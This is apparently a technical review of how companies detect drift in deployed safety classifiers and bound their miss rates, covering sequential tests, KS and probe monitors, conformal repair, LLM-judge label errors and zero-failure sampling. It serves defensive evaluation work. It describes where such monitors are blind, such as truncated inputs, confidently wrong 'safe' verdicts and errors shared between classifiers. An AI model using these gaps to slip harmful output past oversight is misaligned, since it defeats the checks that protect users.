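Companies run monitors repeatedly, and the risk of a false alarm grows with each run. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and runs every day on new texts, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 79%. The company could divide the 5% among the 30 days, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that such corrections make a test much less sensitive.

Sequential tests avoid this by treating monitoring as a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each text that the flag rate has risen above its reference value μ. If x is 1 for a flagged text and 0 otherwise, the update is

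new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(x − μ)),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the text arrives. If the flag rate is still μ, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth *ever* reaches 20 to one in 20. So if the flag rate never rises, a monitor that raises its alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so, however long it runs.

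With a reference flag rate of 1.09% and a λ of 1, each flagged text nearly doubles the wealth, and each unflagged one reduces it by about 1.1%. If the flag rate rises to 1.94%, wealth grows by about 0.26% per text on average, and the alarm comes after roughly 1,200 texts. The company doesn't have to decide in advance how many texts to collect, but it does need to know the reference rate, and estimating that rate from a small sample weakens the guarantee.

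Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the same idea to errors instead of flags. Their monitor keeps a lower bound on the current error rate that is valid at all times, and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the upper bound on the source error plus a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level, whatever kind of drift occurs. The method tests directly for harmful drift, but it requires true labels for some of the new texts. These labels may arrive late.

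They also examined a popular alternative, the conformal test martingale, which bets that new examples will rank as unusual compared with earlier ones. In simulations, it responded much the same to slow benign drift as to slow harmful drift, even though it was given the true labels. It also failed when the data had already changed before monitoring began, because it only tests for changes within the stream. A company that switches all its traffic to a new generator overnight therefore needs a reference sample from before the switch.

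### A large test on safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a KS monitor on four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller models based on DeBERTa. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five other collections, which included paraphrased harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish, and public jailbreak prompts. Leong ran every combination of classifier and collection with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 cases.

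The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference from the start of the stream. It counted as successful if it raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. It succeeded in 86.8% of cases. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 texts after the change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every changed stream, so all the failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream.

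These figures are weak evidence about harmful drift. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the harm rate jumped from almost 0% to almost 100%, and the gap in scores in the formula above could approach 1 instead of 0.009. A classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm quickly while making no errors. Leong states that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The benchmark also used prompts rather than a generator's outputs.

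Harmless text can easily set off an alarm. One of the collections contained long harmless documents with harmful passages hidden inside them, but the software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 examples, the classifiers therefore received only harmless text. The monitor still reacted within 25 to 47 texts on average, so those results mostly measure a change of format.

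The delay also depended on both the classifier and the text. With Llama Guard 3, it averaged 94 texts for the Singlish prompts and 42 for the jailbreaks. With the fine-tuned DeBERTa, it averaged 32 and 24. A threshold or window that suits one guard model may not suit another.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic caused more trouble. Leong calibrated the monitor for DeBERTa on one collection of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture that added chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. Leong had already removed prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing, so unfiltered traffic might well have caused more false alarms. A new generator could also raise the false-alarm rate if it wrote harmless answers in a wider range of styles.

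When only a small share of the stream changed, that share had to reach 20% before a KS monitor with a window of 100 detected the change in at least 80% of simulated streams. CUSUM, a running total of unusually high scores, could detect a share of 4% after about 930 texts. But its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, because it was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two. MMD on embeddings detected all 120 changed streams as soon as its first full window of 100 texts arrived. Its false-alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, measured on only 30 windows per classifier.

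### What happened after the alarm

Leong also tried to repair the classifiers' confidence after an alarm, using weighted conformal prediction, which weights old calibration texts by their density ratios and returns a set of labels. Leong estimated the ratios by training a logistic regression to separate old embeddings from new ones.

For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the old texts from the new ones perfectly. It gave every old text a ratio of almost zero, and the software raised all of these to the minimum allowed weight of 0.1. Equal weights are the same as no reweighting, so the repair did almost nothing, and it produced no error message. A low effective sample size normally reveals bad weights, but here it was at its maximum of 300 because all the weights were equal.

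With ratios this extreme, the exact method would have produced sets containing both labels, which at least shows that the classifier is uncertain. Capping the weights hid the problem. When Leong first compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers, coverage on the jailbreak prompts rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the 90% target. However, all the calibration texts were harmless and all the new ones harmful. This difference goes beyond covariate shift, so the theory gives no reason to expect the same improvement elsewhere.

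### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

A monitor might get closer to the real question by tracking predicted errors instead of texts or scores. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the true errors in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with the output of a second model:

1. Train the second model on labelled source data to predict where the first one makes large errors.
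2. Choose a cutoff that picks out high-error examples with few mistakes.
3. Track the share of new examples above the cutoff, and raise an alarm when it has clearly increased.

The test's limit on false alarms assumes that examples the second model wrongly picks out do not become more common. Checking this assumption requires labels. A generator could violate it by producing more borderline but harmless text that the classifier still classifies correctly. The monitor may also miss a real rise in errors, because the second model may not recognize a new form of harm.

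On simulated shifts in four tables of data, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On real shifts between US states and years in census data, it detected 48% of the harmful ones, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues didn't test it on text.

Sandoval and Topcu use a similar idea for guard models. Their probes, introduced earlier, estimate the probability that each of the guard model's verdicts is wrong. If these probabilities are well calibrated on current traffic, their average equals the guard model's error rate. Drift can ruin the calibration, so their monitor runs a sequential test on counts of doubtful verdicts instead of relying on the average. It counts "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately because missed harm can only appear among the "safe" ones.

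To test this, they removed ten harm categories from the probes' training data and then injected them one at a time into traffic checked by Llama Guard 3. The injected share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. With ten random seeds per category, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. The median injected share at the alarm was 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since the injections began, roughly 420 of them from the new category. The experiment didn't test a category that stayed at 1% of traffic.

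The probes were only slightly faster than a simple KS monitor. KS on the guard model's scores also detected all 100 injections, at a median share of 13.4%. It raised no false alarms on 90 streams without drift, while the probe monitor raised 14, so some of the probes' speed advantage may come from a more sensitive setting.

After an alarm, the system labelled 300 items from the new mixture, refitted the probes, and tested them on another 300. It could try up to four times. A repair counted as successful if, compared with before the drift, the share of harm caught had fallen by no more than five percentage points and the false-positive rate had risen by no more than five. This worked in 79 of 100 episodes and took a median of 600 labels. But in 35 of those 79, the new probes caught no more harm than the old ones, so the old ones would also have met the condition on harm caught. In those cases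 the labels were useful mainly for showing that no repair was needed.

A monitor can also miss new drift after earlier drift has been added to its reference data. Sandoval and Topcu ran some injections one after another, adding each repaired category to the reference mixture. In two of the five sequences, the fourth or fifth category set off no alarm. Since only an alarm triggers labelling, the company would never have learned whether the new category was causing errors.

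All of this depends on labels from GPT-5-Nano, which were used both to train the probes and to judge whether a repair had worked, so any mistake GPT-5-Nano made consistently would go unnoticed. When the probes corrected Llama Guard 3's verdicts on the dataset behind the drift experiment, agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose from 92.3% to 94.3%, but agreement with human annotators fell slightly, from 95.0% to 94.6%.

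*DriftGuard* (2026) combines five monitors for toxicity moderation. Four track word patterns, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty and its predicted toxicity. The fifth tracks missed harm, which the experiments measured using true labels. For live use, the paper suggests replacing those labels with delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of high-risk words.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence or disagreement

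Other methods estimate the classifier's accuracy on new text directly instead of raising an alarm. Garg and colleagues proved that no such estimate can be right for every kind of shift, and proposed a method called average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source texts below it equals the classifier's error rate on those texts. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 5% of source texts and 5% of them have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 8% of the new texts fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 8%.

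A simpler method, which Garg and colleagues used for comparison, trains two classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. It estimates error as the share of new texts on which the two classifiers disagree.

| New data | Average miss, thresholded confidence | Average miss, disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 points | 17.9 points |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 7.1 points | 16.7 points |
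| Images of kinds absent from training, four datasets | 7–20 points | 21–30 points |

The figures are the gaps, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. Thresholded confidence did better throughout, but its estimates were least accurate on kinds of images absent from the classifier's training data, the case most like a new form of harm.

Estimating error from a classifier's confidence fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. In a simulation by Sahoo and colleagues, most wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.8. If a guard model passes every text in a new form with high confidence, the estimated error doesn't rise. The estimate can also rise when there is no drift. Sandoval and Topcu built a monitor on thresholded confidence, and it raised an alarm on all 90 drift-free streams because the share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% during calibration to 7.3% in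 later clean traffic.

Disagreement between two classifiers doesn't reveal errors that both make. In the earlier example, two copies of the narrow classifier would both pass every polite harmful text and never disagree, so the estimated error would be 0% when the true error is 5%. Classifiers trained on the same data are especially likely to share errors, but the comparison of four judges found many shared errors even among models from different developers.

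Both methods also estimate average accuracy, which barely depends on missed harm when harm is rare. In the earlier example, accuracy fell by only 0.045 percentage points when the miss rate rose from 5% to 50%. On toxic comments, the better of the two estimates was off by about 7 percentage points, or about 160 times that drop.

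## How many fresh labels does it take to bound the miss rate?

A company can measure how much harm the classifier misses by labeling outputs from the new generator, but not by monitoring drift. If the company draws 59 harmful outputs at random and the classifier catches them all, the company can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Finding those 59 is the hard part, because at a harm rate of 0.1% the company would have to search about 59,000 outputs.

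### Passing with no misses, or with a few

If the true miss rate is p, the classifier catches n randomly drawn harmful texts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 5%, n is 58.4, which rounds up to 59. Engineers call this a zero-failure test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that estimates shoppers' ages. A miss-rate limit of 0.5% requires 598 texts, and a limit of 0.2% requires 1,497.

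The bound holds even if some harmful texts are harder to catch than others, as long as the texts are drawn randomly and independently. Fifty-nine replies from one conversation wouldn't be independent. Finding 59 harmful outputs takes 59,000 labels on average, but a company that wants to be 95% sure of finding that many would need to label about 72,000. At 30 seconds each, even 59,000 labels take nearly 500 hours.

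A good classifier can easily fail a test that allows no misses. One with a true miss rate of 2% catches all 59 texts only 30% of the time. Allowing a few misses makes a good classifier more likely to pass, but it takes more labels to support the same 5% limit on the miss rate.

| Misses allowed | Harmful texts needed | Outputs to label at a 0.1% harm rate | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 2% |
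|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 93,000 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 124,000 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 153,000 | 63% |
| 5 | 208 | 208,000 | 76% |

A test with some misses still gives an upper limit on the miss rate. According to *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023), one failure in 60 trials gives a limit of 7.7%, and two failures give 10.1%.

The company has to choose its row in advance. Suppose it starts with 59 texts and moves down a row whenever the classifier misses too many. A classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 5% then has about an 11% chance of passing by the fourth row, instead of 5%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe the same bias in legal document searches, where teams that stop as soon as their estimate reaches the target usually fall short of it.

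The 59 texts can also be used to set the threshold. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues lower the threshold until the software catches every positive example, then report how many negatives it wrongly flags. They warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make the result look too good. The 5% limit still holds if the texts are drawn at random, because the chance that more than 5% of harmful texts score below the lowest of the 59 is again 0.95⁵⁹. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, and a single text with an unusually low score can add many.

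### Flagged outputs and elicited outputs

Labelling only the outputs that the classifier flags takes much less work, but it doesn't measure the miss rate. In a million outputs with a harm rate of 0.1%, the hypothetical classifier with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 10,940, of which 950 are harmful. Labelling all 10,940 gives its precision exactly and its false-positive rate almost exactly. But the labels would be the same whether the classifier had passed 50 harmful texts or 5,000, because none of those texts is in the sample. Users' appeals against blocked answers also leave out the harmful texts that the classifier passed.

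Another shortcut is to have testers provoke harmful outputs, for example with a jailbreak. If the classifier catches all 59 harmful outputs in a random sample from one jailbreak, the 5% limit applies to harmful outputs from that jailbreak. If outputs of that kind make up 60% of the harm in real traffic, the overall miss rate could be as high as 0.6 × 5% + 40% = 43%. Testing more kinds of harm shrinks the untested 40%, but testers can't deliberately provoke a kind that nobody has thought of.

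### Sampling more where misses are likely

A company can label a larger share of the outputs with higher scores and correct for this by weighting. Each labeled text counts as 1/q texts, where q is the probability that it was chosen for labeling. The estimated number of missed texts is then right on average, as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of being labeled. Suppose the company divides the million outputs by score and buys 21,000 labels.

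| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Labels | Each labelled text counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,940 | 950 | 1,000 | 10.9 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Lower | 969,060 | 10 | 10,000 | 96.9 |

In about nine samples out of ten, the lowest band yields no harmful text, and the company estimates about 40 misses instead of the true 50. In most of the others, the band yields one harmful text, which counts as 97 misses. The standard error of the estimated miss rate is about 3 percentage points, compared with nearly 5 for 21,000 labels chosen at random.

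Much of this advantage disappears if the company wants a guaranteed limit. If it labels 10,000 texts from the lowest band and finds none harmful, the whole band could still contain about 290 harmful texts, which would put the miss rate at 26%. To bring that down to 10%, the company would need to label about 44,000 texts from that band and find none harmful.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a method that divides the data into groups and samples unevenly within each. The experiments estimated overall error rates on tabular data and images, not missed harm in text. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the method's mean squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. The gains depend on how well the scores used to guide sampling predict errors. On a breast cancer dataset,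 sampling by a poorly predictive score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but combining that score with grouping was better than random.

A safety classifier's scores may be a poor guide to which harmful items it misses. Sandoval and Topcu report that the harmful items their classifiers missed tended to have confident "safe" verdicts. A new form of harm could put most of the misses in the lowest score band, where the company samples least.

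### Using a second classifier to find candidates

A second classifier can search the outputs that the first one passed. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful texts, flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and makes errors unrelated to the first classifier's. Among the 989,060 passed outputs, it flags about 45 of the 50 harmful texts that the first one missed, along with 989 harmless ones. People then need to label only about 1,034 texts to find about 90% of the misses.

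If the two classifiers share blind spots, the second might flag only 10 of the 50. The company would then count 10 misses and 950 catches and report a miss rate of 1%. This is a realistic concern because the comparison of four judges found many shared errors. The search therefore gives only a lower limit on the number of misses. An upper limit requires a random sample of the texts that both classifiers passed, which are again numerous and almost all harmless.

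### When the labels are wrong

Companies often use an LLM judge to supply the labels. If harm is rare, most of the "harmful" labels from even an accurate judge are wrong, and texts that the classifier correctly passed are counted as misses. The table shows this effect for the same million outputs, assuming that the judge errs equally often on harmful and harmless texts and independently of the classifier. The last column is for a classifier that flags the same harmless texts but misses all the harmful ones.

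| Share of texts the judge mislabels | Texts labelled harmful | Apparent miss rate, true rate 5% | Apparent miss rate, true rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1,100 | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,998 | 52.0% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 10,980 | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 100,800 | 98.2% | 99.0% |

With a judge that errs on 10% of texts, a good classifier and a useless one look almost the same in an audit. On a sample that is half harmful, the same judge would put the good classifier's miss rate at about 14%, so a judge's agreement on a balanced benchmark is little evidence of how well it would work in an audit. Errors that the judge shares with the classifier lower the estimated miss rate instead, and it would be zero if the two always agreed.

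The company can have people recheck every text the judge flags as harmful. In a sample of 59,000 outputs, they would label about 5,900 texts and confirm about 53 of the 59 harmful ones. The six the judge missed may be the same ones the classifier misses.

A statistical correction is cheaper but less reliable here. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, the formula that recovers a changed harm rate from a classifier's flag rate, also works for a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. As with the classifier's flag rate, this uncertainty dominates when harm is rare. With 10,000 harmless test texts and a judge that wrongly flags 10% of them, the standard error is about four times the harm rate. If a judge flags nothing, as happened in one test in *Catching One in Five*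 (2026), no correction can recover the true rate.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the data changes if the judge's errors depend only on the correct label. A new generator can violate that condition. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured judges' error rates separately on answers from two models. For biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the less accurate model appear more accurate. The study used exam questions rather than safety labels, but its results suggest that a company should remeasure its judge's errors for each new generator.

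### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a judge's labels without trusting them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the judge's average on a large sample and correct it using a smaller sample that people have also labelled. With a weight λ on the judge's labels, the estimate is

λ × (average judge label, large sample) + average of (human label − λ × judge label), small sample.

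For any fixed λ, the judge's errors cancel out on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Both samples must be random draws from the new generator's outputs. With λ = 0, the formula uses only the human labels.

A bad judge adds noise, however. With 10,000 human labels, a harm rate of 0.1% and a judge that errs on 10% of texts, setting λ to 1 gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.03 from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, so the result is almost never worse than using human labels alone. In this example the best λ is about 0.01, and using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by less than 1%.

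A judge that misses 10% of harmful texts and flags 0.1% of harmless ones would reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate the harm rate by about 43%. For estimating the rate of harmful texts that the classifier misses, which are only 0.005% of outputs, the reduction would be about 4%, even if the judge's errors were unrelated to the classifier's. For rare misses, the judge is more useful for choosing which texts people should read.

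### Tracking errors as labels arrive

Labels often arrive late, for example after a review or an investigation. The sequential error monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas can process them one at a time or in batches. To track missed harm, the company would feed it only harmful texts and record whether the classifier caught each one. If 0.1% of texts are harmful, a thousand random labels yield one data point on average. If user complaints reveal missed texts before other harmful texts are labeled, the early labels exaggerate the miss rate.

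When the data keep drifting, the monitor tracks the average error since monitoring began, which can hide a recent jump. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of the first 1,000 harmful texts, and a new generator then raises its miss rate to 50%. The average passes 10% only after another 125 harmful texts, or about 125,000 random labels, and the alarm comes later still. Restarting the monitor at each release avoids this delay.

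Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) added machine labels to this monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled examples. In a test on a question-answering model, the error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. Better labelling models shortened the delay. However, errors in that test were far more common than harm usually is.

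### Do developers retest their classifiers?

Developers do revise their safeguards around model releases. After launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the constitution of its biology classifier (the written description of what to block and allow) and retrained the classifier on new data based on it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful content. Anthropic wanted to block fewer harmless requests, so it changed the policy rather than the generator. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic designed the safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as before but allow some searches for software vulnerabilities. Old labels for those searches would then be wrong, and a retest would need new ones.

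OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that, based on retrospective testing, it believes its production safeguards would have prevented an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It has since strengthened those safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. Such a test shows whether a known problem is fixed, but one incident can't bound a miss rate. In a September 2026 update on OpenAI's alignment tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

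Published figures rarely measure the miss rate on a new generator's ordinary output. Meta's 6.9% for Llama Guard 3 comes from a fixed test set, and Anthropic's 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the share of traffic flagged. To support an upper limit on the miss rate, a developer would have to publish how many harmful outputs it tested, how it chose them and how many the classifier missed. If the classifier missed none of 300 randomly chosen harmful outputs, for example, the limit would be 1%.

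Retraining requires a second set of labels for testing, because a classifier may do better on texts it has trained on. In one of Sandoval and Topcu's drift episodes, refitting the probes on up to 3,720 labels did not change the share of harm caught. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 itself on 480 labelled items raised the share it caught by about six percentage points, but in four of five runs it then flagged too many harmless items. Each repair was judged on 300 labels, which gave the estimated share of harm caught a standard error of 3 to 7 points. That is about as large as the five-point tolerance, so some repairs may have passed or failed by chance.
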